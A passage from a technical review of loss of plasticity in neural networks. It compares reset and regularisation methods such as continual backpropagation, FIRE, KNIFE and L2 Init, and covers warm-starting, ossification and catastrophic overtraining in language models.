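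On CIFAR-100 with classes added over time, continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity and left almost no dead units. On Continual ImageNet, it outperformed the other methods tested. By the 5,000th task, its final accuracy was only slightly higher than that of a network reinitialised for every task, but it reached its best accuracy after ten epochs, compared with about 125 for the reinitialised network. Continual backpropagation had evidently kept useful features that a full reset would have destroyed.

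The utility measure is a heuristic, as the researchers acknowledge, and it does not account for redundancy. Two identical units with large outputs both have high utility, although the network could do without one of them.

ReDo did less well in a preliminary test on the simulated ant-like robot. Combined with L2 regularisation, it performed much better than standard training but worse than L2 regularisation alone, and its performance still declined over time. On the five image problems, however, Kumar and colleagues found that ReDo, continual backpropagation and L2 Init performed about equally well.

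### Whether lasting learning requires randomness

Dohare and colleagues conclude from these results that sustained deep learning "requires a random, non-gradient component". They are claiming both that gradient descent on the task is not enough and that the missing component has to be random.

There is strong evidence for the first claim in networks with standard architectures and activation functions. The second conflicts with results in the same article, where L2 regularisation kept improving the network's performance on Continual ImageNet for at least 5,000 tasks without adding any noise. In other work, L2 Init, penalties on singular values, and layer normalisation combined with weight decay have also preserved plasticity over long sequences without adding randomness after the initial draw.

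Random replacement helped in some cases where a deterministic penalty fell short. On permuted digits, L2 regularisation reduced the loss of learning ability but did not eliminate it. In reinforcement learning, L2 regularisation prevented a decline only when it was so strong that agents got stuck with mediocre behaviour, and some decline remained for one of three simulated robots. Adding random replacement through continual backpropagation solved the problem for all three robots and allowed a weight decay a tenth as large.

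The best theoretical argument for randomness comes from Joudaki and colleagues, who proved that gradient descent cannot separate units that are exact copies. Penalties that apply the same rule to every unit cannot separate them either. L2 regularisation shrinks both copies equally, and a penalty for non-perpendicular rows gives both the same gradient. L2 Init can separate them, but only because it pulls each copy towards its own initial weights, which were drawn at random before the first task.

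*Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* also argues that resets are necessary, by analysing how gradient descent trains a single ReLU unit when an adversary controls the targets. It proposes resetting a unit when its firing rate has collapsed. A single unit is an extreme case, though, because other units in a wide network can compensate for a dead one, as they did in Nakatsuka and Kubo's permuted-digit experiment.

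The evidence better fits a weaker version of the claim, that a network needs some way to preserve or restore the variety that training on tasks removes. Fresh random weights can do this, but so can stored initial weights or a penalty for losing variety.

### FIRE and the nearest isometric weights

A method can also restore a useful property of fresh weights without using any fresh weights. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, propose doing this just before new data arrive. For each weight matrix $W$, they look for the closest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length one:

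$$\min_{\widetilde W}\ \|W - \widetilde W\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \widetilde W^\top \widetilde W = I.$$

The distance measures how much of the trained network the reset discards, and the constraint ensures isometry. The exact solution is

$$\widetilde W = W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}.$$

This keeps every input and output direction that training has found and sets all the singular values to one. For example, singular values of 3 and 0.2 would both become 1.

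The researchers justify the constraint with three bounds, which link near-isometric weights to lower sharpness, higher feature rank and more equal activity among units. Let $\epsilon$ be the norm of $W^\top W - I$. If $\epsilon = 0.6$, every unit's dormancy score lies between 0.5 and 2, so no unit is close to dormant. But the proof assumes zero-mean Gaussian inputs. Inputs from an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, so a unit can still be dead in a perfectly isometric layer.

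Computing the exact solution is expensive, so FIRE approximates it. It divides $W$ by its norm and then repeats the update

$$X \leftarrow 1.5\,X - 0.5\,XX^\top X,$$

which moves each singular value $\sigma$ to $1.5\sigma - 0.5\sigma^3$. Five rounds were enough for most of the benefit and added less than 1% to training time. Five rounds do not produce a fully isometric matrix, though. They raise a singular value of 0.5 to almost 1, one of 0.1 to 0.66, and one of 0.01 to only 0.08. The experiments therefore support making singular values more even, but do not show that they must all be equal.

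Han and colleagues tested FIRE on image classification with three pairs of network and dataset. In one test, networks trained on 10% of the data and then on all of it. FIRE generalised better than every alternative on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a method that uses the data to decide how much to shrink the weights did better. In another test, the data arrived in ten stages. A full reset caused a sharp drop in accuracy at every stage, whereas FIRE caused little or none. Networks trained with L2 Init or Parseval regularisation learned more slowly, especially on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which suggests that applying a constraint at every step can interfere with learning the current task.

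ReDo and continual backpropagation did poorly in these tests, even though continual backpropagation had eliminated the loss of plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment. Han and colleagues cite earlier evidence that methods for maintaining trainability do little to improve generalisation. The two studies also used different networks and training procedures, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

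In the reinforcement learning experiments, the researchers reset each agent once, halfway through training, and started all methods from the same saved network and stored experience. They tested three Atari games known for severe plasticity loss, and FIRE beat shrink and perturb in all three. FIRE also beat a full reset in Asterix and was competitive with it in the other two games. On three tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, shrink and perturb was competitive with FIRE.

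In the language-model test, by contrast, full resets did worse than ordinary training. Han and colleagues trained a model with about 100 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then on a mixture of that text and a broader collection of web pages. They began the second phase from the best saved model, and from models saved after 30,000 and 60,000 steps. The longer the first phase had lasted, the worse the ordinary model did in the second, but its pretrained weights were still a better starting point than fresh ones. FIRE, with no tuning, beat both ordinary training and a carefully tuned version of shrink and perturb, and it still worked well from the 60,000-step model.

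FIRE's success is evidence that a network can regain plasticity without its original weights, their distribution or new random numbers. It doesn't show that isometry is the only property that matters, because the projection also changes the scale of the weights and the sharpness of the loss surface.

### How to draw replacement weights

If a method uses new random weights, they have to work inside a network that has already been training. A new unit with zero outgoing weights learns slowly at first, because its incoming weights receive no gradient until its outgoing weights have moved away from zero.

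Plasticity injection avoids this delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* describes it as a way to increase plasticity without changing the number of trainable parameters or the network's predictions. The method freezes the last layers of the network and adds two identical copies of newly initialised layers, one trainable and one frozen. The network's output becomes the old output plus that of the trainable copy, minus that of the frozen copy. The two copies cancel at first, so the predictions stay the same, but the trainable copy can learn immediately. The method also serves as a diagnostic test, because if an agent improves after the injection, its old network had probably been losing plasticity.

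Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, apply the same idea to individual units. In their method, KNIFE, a unit is stagnant if the ratio of its gradients to its incoming weights, averaged over time, is below a quarter of the layer's average. KNIFE replaces each stagnant unit with a frozen copy of it, a new trainable unit, and a frozen copy of the new unit with its outgoing weights negated. It also treats units that change unusually fast.

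Plasticity injection usually draws all its new weights with the Kaiming rule. KNIFE uses that rule only for incoming weights. It gives the new unit a small positive bias so that it is more likely to be active, and matches the spread of its outgoing weights to that of the next layer's current weights. Liu and colleagues tested the difference with teams of agents that fight battles in the video game StarCraft. The table gives win rates in per cent.

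| Method | Two alternating tasks | Gradually drifting tasks | One fixed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNIFE | 91.2 | 94.7 | 60.9 |
| KNIFE with Kaiming weights | 88.4 | 89.5 | 57.9 |
| Plasticity injection, better of two timings | 84.5 | 82.3 | 54.0 |
| ReDo | 81.2 | 79.2 | 50.3 |
| No intervention | 82.5 | 82.8 | 51.0 |

The method of drawing weights made a difference of 3 to 5 points. Even with Kaiming weights, KNIFE beat plasticity injection by 4 to 7 points, so the choice of which units to renew, and how often, probably matters at least as much. When the researchers applied KNIFE to units that were not stagnant, the win rate on the alternating tasks fell to 77.5%, below that of agents without any intervention.

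The positive bias may not explain much of the gain. KNIFE sets it to half the standard deviation of the incoming weights, so a new ReLU unit is active on an input vector $x$ with probability $\Phi(0.5/\|x\|)$. With 64 inputs of typical size 1, this is 52.5%, compared with 50% without the bias. The bias matters only if the inputs are small, so the matched outgoing weights are the more likely source of the benefit, although the experiment changed both at once.

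### Resetting weights or whole units

Replacing a unit discards all its connections, including any that are still useful. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, propose resetting individual weights instead. According to *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026), their method scores each weight $w$ by its size $|w|$ or by $|w \cdot g_w|$, where $g_w$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. The second score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The method then selects weights with a pruning rule and resets each one to either a new draw from the initial distribution or that distribution's mean, which is usually zero.

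Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared this method with ReDo and continual backpropagation, which reset whole units, in continual supervised learning. Resetting weights preserved plasticity better than resetting units in networks with few units and in networks with layer normalisation. In larger networks without layer normalisation, both approaches worked equally well.

Network size matters because one unit is a tenth of a ten-unit layer but only a thousandth of a 1,000-unit layer. Layer normalisation may cause trouble because a new unit changes the layer's mean and variance, and therefore the outputs of all the other units, even if its own outgoing weights are zero. Resetting a single weight causes a much smaller disturbance.

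### The cost in lost knowledge

Most of these methods protect a network's ability to learn but do little to preserve what it has already learned. Kumar and colleagues compared L2 Init with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on 20 permuted-digit tasks. EWC reduces forgetting by pulling weights towards their values at the end of earlier tasks. The first column of the table gives accuracy while learning, and the second gives the average fall in accuracy on earlier tasks by the end.

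| Method | Accuracy while learning (%) | Later fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 Init | 81.1 | 63.4 |
| EWC | 75.8 | 39.0 |
| Both | 80.0 | 51.1 |

Adding L2 Init to EWC raised accuracy on new tasks by 4.2 points but increased forgetting by 12.1 points. Some of the extra forgetting may have occurred because the network had learned more and so had more to forget. The researchers did not tune the two penalties for this test, and a different balance might cause less forgetting.

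Continual backpropagation has a similar weakness, because its utility measure is based only on current data. A unit that was essential for an earlier task but contributes nothing to the current one is likely to be replaced. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term utility that would track which units were useful in the past.

How much a network loses in a reset depends heavily on whether old data remain available. A reinforcement-learning agent with a large store of past experience can relearn from it after a full reset, while an agent without one has to start again. All of FIRE's tests allowed access to past data, so the demonstrated benefit of staying near the trained weights is mainly faster relearning.

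Discarding old knowledge gradually may be better than keeping it all or removing it at once. KNIFE slowly shrinks its frozen units and deletes them when their weights are close to zero. Of all the settings Liu and colleagues tried, deleting the frozen units immediately led to the worst performance. Performance was slightly lower when they kept the units permanently, because outdated behaviour continued to influence the agents on new tasks.

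## Whether new networks are still the most plastic starting point at large scale

The plasticity experiments use a fresh network as the baseline, and trained networks fall short of it. Most engineers, however, assume that a trained network is the better starting point. They take a model already trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and train it a little further on their own data (fine-tuning), because this usually takes far fewer examples and steps than starting from random weights. Both views can be correct, because a trained network may fit new data faster than a fresh one but end up less accurate on unseen examples.

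### Warm-starting

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer residual network on half of CIFAR-10 until it converged, then on the whole dataset. This is called warm-starting, because the second phase begins from the weights of the first. The warm-started network fitted the training data as well as one trained on everything from random weights, but with the Adam optimiser it scored 74.4% on unseen images, compared with 78.0% for the fresh network. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100 (35.0% and 41.4%) but almost vanished on photographs of house numbers (93.5% and 93.6%). When images were added 1,000 at a time, warm-starting greatly shortened training, but the accuracy gap widened as the data accumulated.

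A few epochs of training on the first half of the data were enough to do some damage. Ash and Adams then tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates in each phase. Some warm-started networks matched fresh ones, but only by losing their head start. They took about as long to train, and their final weights bore little relation to their starting weights.

Unbalanced gradients may be one reason for the damage. In the second phase, unfamiliar images produced much larger gradients than images the network had already fitted, so the two halves of the data did not influence the network equally. Applying shrink and perturb before the second phase evened out the gradients, and the network still learned faster than a newly initialised one. In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, shrinking the weights leaves every predicted class unchanged but makes the network less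 confident, so familiar images produce sizeable gradients again.

These experiments used no data augmentation and no learning-rate schedule, which limits how far they apply to ordinary practice. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues later removed a similar gap by fixing the weight norms and raising the learning rate again for the second phase. Ash and Adams point out that their result does not contradict the success of pretraining when the new dataset is small. Half of CIFAR-10 is much less useful for training than the full dataset, which is large enough to train a good network from scratch.

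### When more data favour random weights

Pretraining should therefore help least when data for the new task are plentiful. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) reports that it can even hurt performance, which the paper calls ossification. With the largest fine-tuning datasets, language models with a million parameters did better when trained from random weights than when pretrained. Small pretrained models could not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data the paper estimates a model of their size needs. The paper acknowledges that large models may behave differently.

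*Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) describes the same pattern in models that predict the properties of molecules. Pretrained models performed better with little data but gained less from each increase in data, and on one dataset newly initialised models overtook them at about 40,000 examples.

Such a crossover may require far more data than anyone has. Suppose each doubling of the data reduces a fresh model's error by 19% and a pretrained model's by 13%. If the pretrained model starts with half the error, the fresh one needs about ten doublings, or 1,000 times as much data, to match it.

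Poor pretraining can bring the crossover closer. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) tested whether repeating text during pretraining causes ossification, defined as doing worse after fine-tuning than a model trained from scratch with the same data and compute. It did, but the effect was large only in an extreme case, where 90% of the training tokens were repeats and the pretrained model performed like one 73 times smaller. After fine-tuning, that model performed like one 1.6 times smaller trained from scratch.

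When pretraining is less extreme, extending it usually still helps, but by less and less. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), more pretraining generally lowered the loss after fine-tuning, but for entries from an invented encyclopedia, almost all of the benefit came early in pretraining. A loss of plasticity would require the benefit to decline, not just level off.

### Language models on a cycle of languages

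Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for such a decline in GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. They trained each model on 5 billion new tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and then began the cycle again. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded the copy. They chose Vietnamese because it is only distantly related to the other eight languages, so training on those languages would help little. They scored each copy by the area under its validation loss curve, which is smaller when the model learns faster or reaches a lower loss.

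The researchers reset the optimiser and repeated the learning-rate warm-up for each language, so stale gradient averages cannot explain the results. At first, more training usually helped. The 314-million-parameter model improved its Vietnamese score by more than 1.5% over its first cycles. Every model then began to get worse, usually later for larger models. The table shows when each model's decline began, based on smoothed scores.

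| Parameters (millions) | Languages trained on before the decline | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 6,100 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 | 2,500 |
| 27 | 16 | 80 | 2,900 |
| 39 | 18 | 90 | 2,300 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 | 5,000 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 | 3,200 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 | 2,900 |
| 314 | 118 | 590 | 1,900 |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to these results:

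$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of language tasks before the decline. Under this formula, doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of only 1.77. The researchers conclude that larger models postpone the loss of plasticity with diminishing returns and cannot prevent it.

The evidence for diminishing returns is weaker than the evidence for a delay. With only eight models and a standard error of 0.10, the 95% interval for the exponent runs from about 0.58 to 1.08. This range includes 1, so growth in direct proportion to size is still possible.

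The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Developers already train beyond this point. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. But the formula may not apply to Llama 3, which is about 25 times as large as the largest model in the study and did not train on one language at a time.

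Models with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters also eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese when they trained on an unchanging mixture of all eight languages. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first score after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. Abrupt changes may therefore speed up the loss of plasticity, but they are not its only cause.

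These declines are small. In the 27-million-parameter model, changing the last language before the probe could change the Vietnamese score by 2%, more than the scores of the 53- and 314-million-parameter models changed over many cycles. This effect does not distort the main trend, for which the probe always followed Russian.

The results also do not show that fresh networks learn Vietnamese better. The researchers compared each model with itself after the first cycle, and a model can decline from its best score and still do far better than a network that starts from random weights. In the language-model test of FIRE, for example, longer pretraining made later learning harder, but the pretrained weights were still a better starting point than fresh ones.

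The internal measurements were as inconsistent as those from small image networks. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant, as did nearly 80% in one layer of the 106-million-parameter model. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which had one of the earliest declines, dormancy stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse. Some attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that each compute a separate weighting of the text) began to attend almost equally to everything, and others to only a few positions. Neither change matched the decline in learning across models.

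### Fine-tuning after very long pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make a model trained in the ordinary way perform worse after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower than that copy on following instructions and about 2% lower on general reasoning questions, roughly the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, and did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

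To explain it, they pretrained small models for different lengths of time and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. They derive this effect in a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Let the layers be $d \times d$ matrices, let the noise in each weight have standard deviation $\gamma$, and let $\sigma$ be the strength of the next pattern. Learning the pattern lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$. But it also enlarges the weights, which amplify the noise and raise the loss by $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. The net change is

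$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma.$$

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the threshold $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the loss after noise by 3, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. The network learns ever weaker patterns as pretraining continues, so beyond some point more pretraining raises the loss after noise, even though the loss without noise keeps falling.

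Fine-tuning changes the weights less randomly than noise does, but it had a similar effect. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models with 30 million parameters on six datasets, using the learning rate that worked best for each new task. With long enough pretraining, the loss on the original web text rose for four of the six datasets, while the loss on the new task rose for only two. Most of the harm was therefore to old knowledge. A smaller learning rate protected that knowledge, but the models then learned the new task less well.

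Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat this as a loss of plasticity, but *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes overtrained models as more plastic and less stable, because the same fine-tuning changes them more. The first reading fits the two datasets on which the models learned the new task less well, and the second fits the four on which they lost old knowledge. OLMo-1B's lower score on following instructions is ambiguous, because answering a request well also takes general knowledge that the model may have forgotten during fine-tuning.

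### The part played by learning-rate decay

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which improves the finished model's predictions. Rofin and colleagues argue that this decay, more than the number of tokens, makes a model fragile. Training at a lower rate stays stable where the loss surface curves more sharply, so the decay lets the weights settle there. The researchers estimated sharpness by adding noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. In two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall. In the smaller model, fine-tuning also started to cause much more forgetting at that point.

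The timing suggests a causal link, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove one. They also measured how well models fitted the fine-tuning data rather than how well the models handled new examples of the same task, so they did not directly test whether sharper models are more plastic.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using either a constant learning rate after warm-up or one of several decaying schedules, and tuned the fine-tuning rate for each model. The 8-billion-parameter model with the constant rate scored 0.8 points below the best decaying-rate model before fine-tuning and 1.1 points above the best one afterwards. The smaller model went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 ahead, and from 1.5 behind to 0.7 ahead when pretrained on 2 trillion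 tokens. Models with flatter loss surfaces tended to do better after fine-tuning (the correlation between sharpness and score was −0.71), though this result is based on only seven schedules.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, flattened the loss surface directly. The gradient of the pretraining loss is almost zero by the end of pretraining, so lower curvature means less forgetting when fine-tuning moves the weights by a given amount. They pretrained a 60-million-parameter model using sharpness-aware minimisation, then trained it to write code. At the same loss on the code, its pretraining loss had risen by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary model. A higher peak learning rate or a shorter decay also gave a better balance between learning and forgetting. In a larger test, they took a billion-parameter model that had already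 been trained on 4 trillion tokens and applied the method only to the last 50 billion tokens of training. The model forgot 31% less when it later learned mathematics.

This success was in keeping old knowledge, not in learning a new task, so it does not conflict with the failure of sharpness-aware minimisation in Koster and Kukla's plasticity experiments.

Learning-rate decay cannot be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile. However, those models also took more steps at low rates because their schedules were longer. The models that became worse at learning Vietnamese had trained at a constant rate after each warm-up. Other pretraining settings also matter. Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay could improve a model after fine-tuning even when it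 worsened the pretraining loss.

### Resetting some pretrained weights before transfer

If most pretrained weights are still useful but some have lost the ability to adapt, resetting only those might help. Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman tested this in *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*. They took three image networks pretrained on ImageNet and, once before fine-tuning, replaced the 5%, 10% or 25% of weights closest to zero. The new values were the mean of the pretrained weights, that mean plus a little noise, or random draws from one of two distributions. They then fine-tuned the networks on textures, brain scans and photographs of fruit.

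The paper reports higher accuracy and faster training for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, but the detailed results for the smallest network are modest. On textures, the best variant raised accuracy from 57.9% to 60.4%. On brain scans, the unmodified network was the most accurate, at 96.1%, but took about 170 epochs to converge, compared with about 100 for the best reset networks. On fruit, accuracy rose by half a percentage point. Only the texture result was statistically significant ($p = 0.04$), and Coetzer and colleagues had picked the best of twelve variants before testing it, which makes a chance result more likely than the p-value alone would indicate.

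Their reason for choosing small weights to replace is also doubtful. They argue that weights near zero receive negligible gradients, but a weight's gradient does not depend on its own size. The best variant on textures replaced small weights with their layer's mean, which is usually also close to zero, so the network changed very little. Any benefit probably did not come from restoring the properties of a random initialisation.

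### Gradual and abrupt change

Small networks usually lose plasticity on sequences of tasks that change abruptly, whereas much real data changes slowly. Liu and Mou made the transitions gradual in three ways. For random labels, they gradually shifted the old labels to equal probabilities for every class, then to the new labels. For permuted pixels, they averaged the old and new images. Their most general method replaced a growing share of the old task's examples with examples from the new task.

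On random-label MNIST, an ordinary network's training accuracy fell from perfect to chance level within 50 tasks. Spreading each change of task over 50 small steps kept accuracy nearly perfect, while using two large steps helped much less. Gradual change also preserved accuracy on unseen data when a small language model learned a series of letter ciphers. With abrupt changes, the model's test score fell to 20% after 50 ciphers. On tasks with permuted pixels, abrupt changes lowered test accuracy by only about 10% over 100 tasks, so gradual change had less loss to prevent.

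Liu and Mou explain the benefit with a theorem. If the loss surface moves only slightly at each step, weights at the bottom of one valley remain inside the same valley and can follow it. The proof assumes that each small change has the form

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) = L_{\text{old}}(W\theta),$$

where $W$ is close to the identity matrix. This guarantees that weights near the old solution solve the new task equally well. Nothing guarantees it for random labels, where even a small change may require the network to memorise something new, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

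Gradual change is easy to arrange only when the old and new data are available together, as they are for a developer updating a language model but often not for a robot in a new building. Making the change gradual also does not remove every cause of decline, because learning still deteriorated in the models trained on a fixed mixture of eight languages, whose task never changed.

The severity of plasticity loss on random labels is therefore a poor guide to its severity in language models. Languages share structure, so a model starts each new one with an advantage that random labels cannot give. In both small networks and language models, though, the ability to learn generally improves at first and later declines, and the decline tends to come later in larger models.

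No one knows whether that decline ever makes a large model less plastic than a fresh one. By Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' formula, a billion-parameter model would not start to decline until after about 360 language tasks. They cite only one earlier study that trained models of this size on a sequence of text tasks, and it used eight.
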